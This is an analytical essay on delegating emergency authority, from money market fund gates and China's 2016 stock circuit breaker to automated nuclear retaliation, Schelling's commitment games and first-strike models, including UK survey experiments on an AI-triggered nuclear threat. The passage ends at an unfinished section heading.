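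The trigger also made some fund managers reluctant to use their reserves. They had liquid assets for this kind of emergency, but spending them would have brought the fund closer to 30%, so they sold longer-term debt into a frozen market instead. Other funds got help from their owners. Cato Institute's *Recent trouble among money market mutual funds* describes how Goldman Sachs bought about $1.8 billion of assets from two of its own funds, and Bank of New York Mellon almost $2.2 billion from one of its own, to keep them above 30%.

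The outflows stopped after the US Federal Reserve began lending to banks on 23 March so that they could buy the funds' assets. Li and colleagues found that daily flows at institutional prime funds improved by about 1.5 percentage points, with the largest gains at the least liquid funds. Similar dollar funds based abroad, which could not use the programme, recovered more slowly. The researchers were judging their own employer's programme, but the comparison with foreign funds is fair. The rule on gates stayed in place, but the loans made funds unlikely to reach its trigger, so investors had less reason to rush to withdraw.

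In July 2023 the SEC removed money market funds' power to impose temporary gates on withdrawals and stopped tying fees to the 30% threshold for weekly liquid assets. SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) concludes that the possibility of gates and fees appears to have encouraged withdrawals, even though no fund imposed them. The ICI, among others, agreed, telling the SEC that its own data and its members' accounts showed that the possibility of a gate had caused heavy withdrawals. The SEC also raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%, which reduces funds' need for emergency powers regardless of what investors believe about those powers.

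### Stock market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading on a whole market when prices move too far in a day. The threshold is published, so everyone can see how close the market is to it.

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A 7% move stopped trading for the rest of the day.

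On Monday 4 January the index fell 5% and trading paused. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reports that investors scrambled to sell before a full-day closure could lock them in. When trading resumed, the index took seven minutes to reach the 7% loss that closed the market for the day. The same thing happened on Thursday, but according to DW the index took only one minute after the pause to reach 7%. The market had been open for 14 minutes in all, which the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016) describes as the shortest trading day ever recorded in China.

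The China Securities Regulatory Commission had defended the breaker on Tuesday, saying the market needed time to get used to it. It suspended the rule on Thursday evening, after four trading days. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes its spokesman as saying the breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect".

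He may well have been right on both points. Something other than the breaker pushed prices down by 5% on each day, and nobody can know how far they would have fallen without it. The rapid fall from 5% to 7% is better evidence of the breaker's effect, since the pause, meant to calm investors, gave them 15 minutes to think about being unable to sell. Even so, two days in one frightened market are weak evidence for a general rule.

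In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation by comparing the same modelled market with and without a breaker. The breaker makes prices swing more violently as they fall towards it, which raises the chance that they will trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. An earlier version of the paper (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports the same result.

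The mechanism resembles the run on money market funds. An investor who may be unable to sell for the rest of the day has a reason to sell now, and each sale moves the price closer to the level that halts trading. Chen and colleagues also examined trading in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 2013 to 2020, and found patterns that fit the model. But the market was usually far from a halt in those years, and prices tend to swing more in a steep fall even without a breaker. Chen and colleagues could compare the same market with and without a breaker only in the model.

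The magnet effect differs slightly from an induced trigger because it can occur without any seller wanting a halt. Most sellers are trying to avoid being caught in one. The effect is much the same in the cost model, where f rises because the market closes on days when it would otherwise have stayed open.

### The case for halts

A pause in trading can give traders time to read the news, raise cash and find buyers. It can also stop a fall caused more by a faulty program or a shortage of bids than by any change in companies' value. A pause can have these benefits even when everyone understands the rule.

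Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, find that market-wide halts help to stabilise markets overall, although they worsen trading conditions at first. A review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy concludes that in most theoretical models any halt is harmful because prices cannot absorb new information during it, while in some models price limits benefit society in certain cases.

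In Chen and colleagues' model, circuit breakers can harm or help welfare, depending on why people trade. A halt blocks useful trades if investors trade mainly to share risks, as when a pension fund sells shares it can no longer afford to hold, but it may save investors from self-inflicted losses if they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs. On any real day a halt blocks both kinds of trade, so its net effect is hard to judge from outside.

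The distance between the thresholds probably matters as well. Analysts quoted by Fortune complained that the Chinese thresholds were too low and too close together. In the American stock market, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 pauses trading for 15 minutes, and only a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Trading paused four times in March 2020, but the index never fell far enough to reach the middle threshold of 13%. An investor who returns from a pause with 13 points left before the market closes has far less reason to rush than one with two points left, as in China. The countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that China's choice of thresholds contributed a good deal to the failure.

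### When reactions work in opposite directions

The same power can prevent some emergencies and cause others. Economists long regarded a bank's power to suspend withdrawals as a cure for runs, and it works in the standard model by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig. In that model, depositors who do not yet need their money withdraw it only because they fear that everyone else will, which would force the bank to sell its investments at a loss. If they know that the bank will stop paying once its spare cash is gone, they know that it will not have to sell and that their money will be there later. They therefore leave their money in the bank, which never needs to use the power.

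Cipriani and colleagues changed the cause of the run from fear that other depositors will withdraw to bad news about the bank's investments. Knowing that the bank can stop withdrawals reassures depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model but frightens them in this one, because stopping withdrawals cannot make a bad investment good. Real panics usually involve both causes. Cipriani and colleagues cite historical evidence that banking crises have often come when the economy was already weak, which favours their model but does not make the older one wrong.

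How soon customers need their money matters too. Cipriani and colleagues describe a model by Merwan Engineer in which depositors are unsure when they will need theirs. Some withdraw early for fear that withdrawals will be suspended when they have a bill to pay. A gate might therefore be safer at an institution whose customers can comfortably wait a fortnight than at one whose customers pay wages from their accounts.

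The cost model can combine opposite reactions. If delegation deters three-quarters of attacks, so that r falls from 2% to 0.5%, but also tempts others to set off the trigger, so that f rises to 3%, the expected loss is 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7, still less than the 2.0 without delegation. If f rises to 4%, the loss is 2.2 and delegation is worse. A principal who counted only the deterred attacks would consider the policy a success in both cases.

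Some emergencies have causes that do not depend on anyone's policy. The rule about money market funds did not cause the pandemic to spread, although it did affect the size of the withdrawals. Suppose the yearly chance of an emergency is 2%, with 1.5 points from accidents and 0.5 from deliberate attacks. If delegation doubles the attacks, r rises only to 2.5%, and the expected loss is 1.5. With f still at 1%, attacks would have to become 4.5 times as common before delegation stopped reducing the expected loss. Delegation can therefore still be worthwhile even if it encourages some attacks, when most of the danger comes from accidents.

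### What others need to know before they react

Opponents act on guesses about the policy, so in the cost model r depends on what they believe, while L depends on what the principal has actually done. If the principal delegates and nobody suspects it, the expected loss stays at 1.3, as in a fixed environment. If the principal keeps all authority at the top but opponents wrongly think it has delegated and attack first, r is 4%, L is 100, and the expected loss is 4.0, which is worse than any row of the table. A principal who refuses to delegate because delegation might provoke an attack therefore gains little unless others know of the refusal and believe it.

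How much others need to know before they respond to a power to act depends on what they mean to do. Believing that someone holds the power and would use it can be enough to deter an opponent or provoke it into striking first. The investors in Cipriani and colleagues' model need to know only that a gate exists and that the board would have good reason to close it. Investors who have not heard about the shock go on as before because they see no emergency coming.

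Someone who wants to set off a trigger on purpose, or stay just short of it, must know what activates it or find out by trial and error, as intruders sometimes do with an automatic cyber defence.

To leave just in time, investors need to know how close the trigger currently is. Prime funds published the relevant figure every working day, and Li and colleagues assume that investors were acting on figures two days old. Each investor also knew that the others were watching the same number, which the asset manager BlackRock told clients had become an "amber flashing light". The figure for daily liquid assets was just as public, but investors had no reason to expect one another to act on it.

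This suggests making the trigger harder to predict. The SEC's 2023 rules require institutional prime funds to charge a fee when net withdrawals in a day exceed 5% of the fund's assets. The SEC argued that investors could use the previous day's liquid assets to predict when a fund would cross the 30% line, but that the current day's withdrawals are harder to predict because they depend on many people's separate decisions. This argument is weaker when a run lasts many days, because heavy withdrawals on one day are a sign of more the next. For stock markets, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trade when prices swing too violently instead of when they reach a set level, and finds in theory that this reduces the magnet effect.

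An unpredictable trigger does not help if people fear the power itself. Some fund companies asked the SEC to let boards close gates at their discretion, with no published threshold. The SEC refused, reasoning that investors unsure when a gate might close could still rush to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. It kept boards' power to stop withdrawals only for a fund that is shutting down permanently, and normally only after the fund's weekly liquid assets have fallen below 10% or its share price has slipped from its fixed value.

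## Delegation as commitment: deterring the emergency

In the cost model, delegation did best when it deterred attacks, but part of that gain came from the delegate's quicker response, which reduced the loss in each attack. Nuclear retaliation has hardly any such effect. It may destroy some weapons that the attacker has held back, but it does not restore a city. The case for authorising it in advance therefore rests almost entirely on preventing the attack, and it has five premises:

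1. The attacker weighs the retaliation it expects.
2. Without delegation, the victim's leaders might be unable or unwilling to retaliate.
3. A delegate or a machine would retaliate.
4. The attacker knows this.
5. Needless use is rare enough not to cancel the benefit.

Suppose that an attack would gain the attacker 10 and that retaliation would cost it 200. The attack pays only if the attacker puts the chance of retaliation below 10/200, or 5%. Delegation therefore deters the attack only if it raises the attacker's estimate from below 5% to above it. If the victim has submarines at sea and the attacker already expects retaliation with a probability of 60%, raising that to 95% doesn't change the attacker's decision. The increase would matter only against an attacker with far more to gain, such as one that expected to gain 150 and so would attack at 60% but not at 95%.

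The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary who is too unintelligent to understand it or too weak to control the people he represents. Such a threat also cannot deter an unintended launch.

Inability and unwillingness to retaliate also need different remedies. Leaders can overcome inability by delegating to a loyal officer who shares their values and can act after their deaths. North Korea's law providing for an automatic strike after an attack on its command mainly addresses inability. But if the leaders would be unwilling to kill millions of people for no gain, an officer who shares their values would be unwilling too. To convince an attacker that retaliation would still follow, the leaders need a delegate with different motives, or a machine.

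Even an automatic system depends on some human choices. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that people have to design it, switch it on and leave any override unused. An attacker may doubt that they will do these things.

### Handing the decision to someone else

Schelling's essay explains why giving up a choice can be an advantage. A buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000, and the seller knows it. If the buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

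The bet is useless unless the seller learns of it in time and the buyer cannot get out of it. Schelling notes that the seller might offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. The third person has a reason to accept, because he would win nothing from a sale at $16,000. A government that binds itself through an officer is similarly vulnerable if the enemy can reach the officer and bargain with him. Delegating to an officer who cannot receive messages is a firmer commitment, provided the enemy knows that he cannot receive them.

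Two sides can also bind themselves at the same time. Schelling imagines people bargaining by letter, where an offer binds the sender as soon as he signs it but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. If the letters cross, buyer and seller may have committed themselves to incompatible prices, which prevents a sale. Two governments could end up at war in the same way if both committed themselves to automatic retaliation over incompatible demands.

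Schelling (1980) uses a small game to apply the idea to delegation in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. One player, Column, moves first and picks I or II. The other, Row, sees the choice and answers with i or ii. An agent, who at first has no say, also receives a payoff from each outcome.

| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
|---|---|---|
| Answer i | Row 5, Column 3, agent 2 | Row 0, Column 2, agent 1 |
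| Answer ii | Row 0, Column 4, agent 1 | Row 1, Column 5, agent 0 |

If Row answers for himself, he picks i after I, because 5 is better than 0, and ii after II, because 1 is better than 0. Column foresees this, picks II and gets 5, leaving Row with 1. The agent prefers answer i whatever Column does. If Row irrevocably gives the agent the decision, Column can expect only 2 from II but 3 from I, so Column picks I and Row gets 5. Even if Row had to pay the agent's 2 out of his own winnings, he would keep 3 instead of 1.

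In a military reading, II is an attack and answer i is retaliation. Retaliating after an attack would leave Row with 0 instead of 1, so Row would not retaliate, but the agent would. Row benefits from the agent's willingness to retaliate because Column expects retaliation and therefore does not attack.

Schelling's real-world examples include extortionists who employ sadists to collect their money, and leaders who conspicuously give all authority to a commander whose motives everyone knows. He adds that it can be rational to choose irrational agents. In the same passage, he describes a proposal to give European governments nuclear weapons. Its supporters argued that those governments might seem less hesitant than the United States in some crises.

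The game leaves out false alarms. Everyone can see Column's move, so the agent never retaliates for an attack that has not happened. A real commander has to judge from radar screens and broken telephone lines whether an attack has begun, and one chosen for his eagerness to retaliate may also be quick to believe that it has. The eagerness that makes him a good deterrent may therefore make needless retaliation more common.

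### Threats that leave something to chance

A leader may not dare to appoint an agent who is certain to retaliate. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" requires only that the agent might retaliate. Suppose that each side would lose 1,000 in an all-out nuclear war, and that a leader wants to protect an ally worth 50 to him. Nobody will believe a threat of certain war, since he would lose 1,000 to save 50.

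He can still do something that creates a 2% chance of war if fighting breaks out, such as giving officers near the front authority to use nuclear weapons. His expected loss from that risk is 20, which is less than the ally is worth, so others can believe that he would accept the risk. The opponent's expected loss is also 20, which is enough to deter an opponent that would gain only 15 by seizing the ally.

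The possibility that an officer will fire without a considered decision from the top is thus part of the threat, though the cost model counted it only as a loss. It deters an attack only to the extent that attacking makes it more likely. If the officers were as likely to start a war in a quiet month as in the middle of a battle, the opponent would face the same 2% risk whether or not it attacked. The delegation would then add to everyone's risk without giving the opponent any reason for restraint.

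### The doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device, buried deep underground, that could destroy all human life. A computer would monitor sensors across the United States and set the device off if they detected, say, five nuclear explosions there.

Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. His machine met most of these requirements better than any real weapon, but he rejected it because it was not controllable. If deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and nobody could stop it.

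A machine that would end human life also adds little deterrence, because an attacker who expects to gain 10 is already deterred by more than a 5% chance of losing 200. But it makes a needless use far more harmful. If ending human life is 100 times as bad as the attack the machine is meant to prevent, an accident rate of one in 10,000 a year does as much expected harm as one attack every 100 years.

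In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), an American bomber sets off a doomsday machine that the Soviet Union has switched on but not yet announced. The title character complains that a secret doomsday machine is pointless. Economists have since examined his complaint formally.

### When the attacker cannot see the commitment

Michael Katz's *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) asks whether an agent's contract can work as a commitment when outsiders cannot read it. In the basic case, where the principal can easily get the agent to do what the principal wants, a secret contract changes nothing, because the other side assumes the agent has instructions to do what the principal would have done anyway.

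A leader who sees no benefit in revenge will leave an order to retaliate out of his secret instructions to commanders. An attacker cannot read the order, so it prevents no attacks, and if there is any chance that an attack will come anyway, the order makes that attack worse for the leader. The attacker can work out that the order is missing without seeing the instructions.

Katz found that a secret contract can matter when the principal cannot freely align the agent's interests with his own. For example, if every officer in a navy fears a court martial for failing to fire, there may be no order that would make them as reluctant to fire as the leader is. An attacker then needs to know only what the officers are like, not what their orders are.

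An attacker will expect a leader known for wanting revenge to have arranged for retaliation after his death, whether or not it has seen the orders. Keeping delegation secret therefore weakens its deterrent effect less when the attacker doubts that the leader could retaliate than when it doubts that he would want to. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret for years, while North Korea published its law.

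Publishing a law does not prove that anyone has built the system it describes, so an attacker still has to rely on imperfect evidence. In *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), Kyle Bagwell showed that even a slight chance of misreading a commitment can, in theory, remove its whole value. The invented figures below illustrate his argument by showing the leader's losses, including 1 for the risk of needless use and another 1 for retaliating.

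| | Attacker holds back | Attacker strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader does not delegate | 0 | 10 |
| Leader delegates | 1 | 12 |

Suppose an attacker gains 1 by striking a leader who has not delegated and loses 9 by striking one who has. It will strike if it believes the chance of delegation is below 10%. If the attacker can see whether the leader has delegated, the leader delegates, the attacker holds back, and the leader loses 1 instead of 10.

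Now suppose that the attacker relies on a spy who is right 99% of the time, and is certain that the leader will delegate. If the spy reports that the leader has not delegated, the attacker assumes the report is wrong and still holds back. The leader can therefore avoid losing 1 by not delegating, so the attacker was wrong to be certain. If neither side randomizes, the only stable outcome is that the leader does not delegate and the attacker strikes, and the leader loses 10, as he would with no spy.

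Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomised strategies. If players may randomise, there is another equilibrium, in which commitment keeps nearly all its value as long as errors are rare. With the figures above, the leader delegates with probability 11/12. The attacker holds back whenever the spy reports delegation, and strikes about one time in ten when the spy reports none. The leader's average loss is about 1.01, compared with 1 with a perfect spy. Van Damme and Hurkens also offered a theory of how players choose among equilibria, which favours this one.

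Their reply fits real governments better than Bagwell's result does. In Bagwell's model, the attacker ignores its spy because it is already certain what the leader has done, but a government that certain would have no reason to employ a spy. Some prior doubt about the leader's choice is enough to make the spy's report worth acting on.

The errors in both models are honest, but a government may want to mislead. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) argues that if automatic retaliation gives a state leverage, the state has a reason to claim it has such a system without taking the risk of building one. The state could hardly prove the claim by showing the enemy its program, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. The enemy might get some evidence from intercepted messages or human sources. A leader who announces the system publicly also stakes his reputation on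 it, and others may find the claim easier to believe if he is losing a war or is known to distrust his own army.

Schelling noticed the same difficulty with threats in general. A man can prove that he has a loaded gun by showing it, but not by saying so. Schelling also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, since they may be the only people who can convince an enemy that the country is not preparing a surprise attack. Lack of proof is useful in a secret ballot, because voters who cannot prove how they voted cannot sell their votes, and nobody gains by threatening them. But it hurts a government that has really delegated, which bears the full risk of needless use and may get little deterrence in return.

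### A policy that would be irrational to carry out

An attacker might see the orders clearly and still doubt that anyone would follow them. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) considered a leader who can probably prevent a terrible attack, but only by sincerely intending to retaliate against a largely innocent population. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill innocent people and save nobody.

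Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend something that would be wrong to do. He also concluded that a rational and good person may be unable to form such an intention, knowing that when the time came they would have every reason not to act on it. It might then be right for that person to try to become less good or less rational in order to form the intention.

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), David Gauthier argued that if adopting a policy of retaliation has the best expected result, even after allowing for the chance that deterrence fails, then it is also rational to retaliate when it does fail. He reasoned that retaliating is part of the policy, so someone who would not go through with it could not sincerely have adopted the policy.

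The obvious objection is that once the missiles have landed, there is nothing left to deter, and the leader can only choose whether more people die. Gauthier gives a good reason for wanting to be a person who would retaliate, and for wanting others to know it, but this is much less clearly a reason to fire after deterrence has failed.

A leader with a machine does not need to settle the dispute, because his only choice is whether to switch it on. He makes that choice before any attack, when he can still weigh the attacks the machine might prevent against the harm it might do. Someone who agrees with Kavka that retaliation would be wrong could still think it right to switch the machine on. But the machine still puts innocent people at risk, because it could retaliate after a false alarm or an attack it failed to deter, and whoever switches it on is morally responsible for that risk.

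The problem returns if the delegate is an officer, because one who reasons like Kavka's good person will not fire after an attack, and an attacker who knows this has less to fear. The principal can look for someone with fewer scruples, or train officers to obey without thinking. Either way, the principal avoids corrupting himself by relying on an officer whose judgement is corrupted, and who must also decide whether the warning is real.

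### How much needless use deterrence can justify

The cost model gives a simple test for pure retaliation, which does nothing to reduce the loss L once an attack has happened. Let r₀ be the yearly rate of attacks without delegation and r₁ the rate with it. If needless use happens at a yearly rate f and costs A each time, delegation reduces the expected loss when

r₁L + fA < r₀L,

which means when

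r₀ − r₁ > f(A/L).

If a needless use is as bad as an attack, A/L is 1, and delegation is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly attack rate by more than the yearly rate of needless use. A fall in the attack rate from 1% to 0.4% justifies at most a 0.6% yearly chance of needless use, or about once in 167 years.

The limit depends on how many percentage points the attack rate falls, not on the share of attacks deterred. If the rate starts at 0.1% a year, even a perfect deterrent justifies no more than one needless use in 1,000 years. Because r₀ is the rate under the deterrence the state already has, a country whose submarines would survive any first strike may have little to gain from an automatic system.

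Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike to be the most willing to accept risky automation. In the formula, these states have the most to gain from delegation, because r₀ may be high and delegation may lower it a good deal. But they may also have few satellites and poor radar, which makes f higher. Greater fear of a first strike therefore does not by itself make delegation worthwhile.

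The test so far treats retaliation as free. If retaliating after an attack does further harm C, counting deaths on both sides and whatever the enemy fires in reply, the condition becomes

r₁(L + C) + fA < r₀L.

If C is as large as L, and the leaders would not have retaliated without delegation, the same fall in the chance of attack from 1% to 0.4% justifies at most a 0.2% chance of needless use. If the enemy also answers a needless use, so that A is twice L, the limit is 0.1%. In either case, delegation would have to prevent more than half of all attacks to justify any risk of needless use. A leader who gives no weight to foreign lives will calculate a higher limit, but the people who would die have no reason to accept it.

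Nobody can establish from experience that f is low enough. Even if the risk were the same every year, a system would have to run for about 500 years without a needless launch before anyone could rule out an annual rate of 0.6% with 95% confidence. Engineers can test the parts and simulate the warnings, but Schwartz and Horowitz note that there is hardly any real data on nuclear war for training or checking an automatic system.

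### Survey experiments on automatic nuclear threats

The fall in the attack rate is as hard to measure as the rate of needless use. Schwartz and Horowitz looked for indirect evidence in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. They asked people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a member of NATO, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

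In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other he announced that an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected the NATO action. Both versions included confirmation from British and American intelligence, which in the automatic version also confirmed that the system was switched on.

The first survey, in September 2023, compared members of the public who read different versions. Its automatic version stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence and the matching one about Putin's control from the two later surveys because a real system might include an override. Because few Members of Parliament (MPs) took part, each read both versions, in random order.

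| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO acted? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Did it make people less willing for the UK to act? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make mistaken use seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

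In the September survey, 20% of people strongly opposed British military action when the threat was automatic, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. But between 42% and 47% supported action in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz also expected the automatic threat to make Russia seem more dangerous and to increase support for military spending, but found no significant effect on either. They suggest that any nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits.

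The results only partly support the idea that automation deters by making retaliation more believable. Automation increased both belief and restraint only in the September survey, which had the strongest wording. In February the public found the automatic threat more believable but was not significantly less willing to act. The MPs were less willing to act but found the threat no more believable.

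Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when facing a computer that nobody could bargain with, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought an automatic threat would be easier to use as an excuse for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

The September answers about mistaken use raise a further doubt about whether the extra opposition came from a calculation about retaliation. Automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear strike by 12.3 points if NATO acted and by over 13 points if it did not. On average, then, people did not think automation made acting more dangerous relative to holding back. If they had weighed the two risks as deterrence theory assumes, automation should not have changed their minds about acting. They may simply have become more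 frightened of the whole situation. The comparison is rough because it combines answers to two separate questions.

Both versions of the scenario also presented the intelligence as confirmed, which gave people knowledge that a real government would struggle to obtain. In their later article, Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a claim of automation need not be certain to have an effect, and that a reasonable chance of its being true might be enough. The surveys did not test this. They also tested a threat meant to protect an invasion, made by a leader who was alive and in control of his forces, so the results have little bearing on whether delegation deters an attack meant to kill the leaders.

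A survey cannot reproduce how a cabinet decides in a crisis, with intelligence officers disagreeing, allies on the telephone and several days to look for a way out. Most MPs would not take part in those decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call the changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". The changes are shifts in opinion about one imagined crisis, so nobody can convert them into a fall in the yearly rate of attacks, which the break-even condition requires.

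## Pre-emption: when a known power brings the attack forward

Deterrence by commitment works against an attacker who hopes to gain something, but a state with nothing to gain may also attack because it expects a war and would rather strike first than be struck first. Schelling gives the example of a man who hears a noise at night, takes his gun downstairs and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

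Schelling first analysed the problem for RAND in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), where he asked whether two rational people could end up shooting only because each feared the other would shoot first. A government considering delegation has to ask whether a commander's power to retaliate will make its opponent more willing to wait or quicker to attack.

### The first-strike game

Suppose two states in a crisis must each decide whether to strike or wait, without knowing what the other has decided. The table shows one state's loss under each outcome.

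| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | S |
| Strike | F | B |

F is greater than 0, so the state does not want a war for its own sake. S is greater than B, so if war is coming anyway, it would rather strike than wait. If it thinks the other side will strike with probability q, waiting costs qS on average and striking costs (1 − q)F + qB. Striking is cheaper when

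q > F/(F + S − B).

The threshold balances the same two errors as the reactor-shutdown threshold. F is the loss from a false alarm, meaning an attack on a state that would not have attacked. S − B is the extra loss from a miss, meaning waiting for a state that then attacks. Schelling gives an equivalent formula in a footnote.

Suppose an opponent facing a government that might delegate has losses of F = 40, B = 60 and S = 100. The threshold is 40/80, or 0.5, so the opponent strikes if it thinks an attack on itself is more likely than not. Striking first keeps its losses fairly low because it would destroy many of the weapons the government would have used to retaliate.

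Suppose the government delegates and the opponent is convinced that retaliation would follow even if the capital were destroyed. The opponent now loses 80 if it strikes first and 90 if both sides strike at the same moment. S is still 100. The threshold rises to 80/90, or about 0.89, so the opponent would strike only if it were almost certain that an attack was coming.

But delegation can also raise q, because the opponent now has to guess what each commander would do as well as what the leaders would do. Schelling notes that a person acting on delegated authority may not make the decision that a president or cabinet would have made after consultation. Suppose the opponent puts the chance of a deliberate attack by the leaders at 45%, and thinks each of six commanders has an independent 2% chance of firing by mistake during the crisis. Its estimate of q rises from 45% to about 51%.

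If the threshold has risen to 0.89, the opponent still waits. But if it believes that its first strike would destroy the commanders' weapons along with the capital, delegation does not change F or B, the threshold stays at 0.5, and an opponent that would have waited now strikes.

Delegation can also make an opponent more afraid and still prevent an attack. An opponent that puts q at 60% will strike if its threshold is 50%. If delegation raises q to 80% but also raises the threshold to 89%, the opponent will wait. Delegation prevents a strike when q was above the old threshold but is now below the new one. It provokes a strike when q was below the old threshold but is now above the new one.

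The timing of the delegation probably affects q more than it affects the threshold. An opponent has had years to get used to a standing arrangement, but may interpret authority delegated during a crisis as preparation to attack. Arceneaux saw this danger in conditional control.

### How far fear spreads

Schelling found that in a simple game between rational players, mutual fear either adds nothing to the original risk of war or makes war certain, though one might expect it to feed on itself. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking without good reason, and both sides knew these chances. With his payoffs, the threshold is again 0.5. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both know that neither has reason to pre-empt, and the risk stays at 20%. If one side's chance is 80%, the other strikes in self-defence, and the first side foresees this and strikes too.

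A government could therefore add several small risks to its command system without any visible reaction, then cross the threshold with the next one. It could learn little from the earlier lack of reaction about how close it was to the threshold.

Schelling's players know each other's payoffs and weaknesses. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied players who do not. Two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Nearly every government would prefer that neither side build, but a very few would build whatever the other did, and neither government can tell which kind it faces.

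Some invented figures show how the fear spreads. Suppose a government loses 100 if only its rival builds, and gains 1 if only it builds. Each government knows only its own cost of building, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. The 1.25% of governments with a cost below 1 will build even if they are sure their rival won't. Given that risk, building is also worthwhile for governments with costs up to about 2.2, which raises the share that build to 2.8%. The higher risk makes building worthwhile at costs up to about 3.8, so the share rises to 4.7%, and then to 7.1%. After 14 rounds of this reasoning every government builds, including the nearly 99% that would not have built if they were sure their rival wouldn't.

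The spread stops if few governments are close to building in the first place. Suppose 98% of governments had costs above 40. Even if the other 2% were certain to build, the risk of facing one of them would justify building only for a government whose own costs were below about 3. The spread also stops if everyone knows one side's true preferences, so one government's openness can be enough.

Baliga and Sjöström found that talk alone can also help, even though any government can lie. In their solution, moderately tough governments send a hostile message, while the toughest and the mildest both send a friendly one. When two governments exchange friendly messages, each learns that the other is not moderately tough. The other is then unlikely enough to build weapons that a mild government will risk not building them. If the toughest governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls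 from certainty to almost zero.

Talking is less useful against the fear of a delegated launch. Baliga and Sjöström point out that it cannot solve a problem caused by an imperfect warning system. Even a president who honestly tells his opponent that he has no plan to attack cannot promise what a commander will believe when a warning appears on radar. They also say that their results on talking do not apply to starting a war if the advantage of striking first is large.

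### When stronger weapons help

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, distinguish a predatory motive for attack, which is what a state would gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour, from a pre-emptive motive, which is what it would save by attacking a neighbour that is about to attack. If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive affects whether peace can last. The pre-emptive motive also matters when each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate, even if the errors are tiny, because neither can be sure what the other has concluded.

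For two equally armed sides, the condition for lasting peace amounts to F being greater than S − B in the first-strike game, which means a threshold above 0.5. Each side must be willing to wait even if it thinks the other is as likely to strike as not. The first example in the table below has a threshold of exactly 0.5.

| Invented example | F | B | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first strike destroys much of the retaliation | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0.50 |
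| New weapons do most harm to whoever is hit first | 50 | 75 | 150 | 0.40 |
| Retaliation is assured | 80 | 90 | 100 | 0.89 |
| War destroys nearly everything, whoever starts it | 900 | 950 | 1,000 | 0.95 |

Every kind of war is worse in the second row than in the first, yet peace is harder to keep because the harm from waiting too long has grown most. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that semi-automatic guns may have this effect in civil wars, and that nuclear weapons usually have the stabilising effect shown in the last row. The published version (2010) keeps the finding that more weapons can make peace easier or harder to sustain.

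Their conclusion about nuclear weapons assumes that when arsenals are very large, it hardly matters who fires first. A government that fears a disarming strike doesn't believe this about its own arsenal, so it considers delegating. Delegation moves the government from the first row to the third only if the opponent believes that the delegate and his weapons would survive.

In their model, unequal strength can also leave neither side with much reason to pre-empt, because the stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side gains little by attacking first. But the weaker side must keep enough weapons to deter an attack.

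### When both sides delegate

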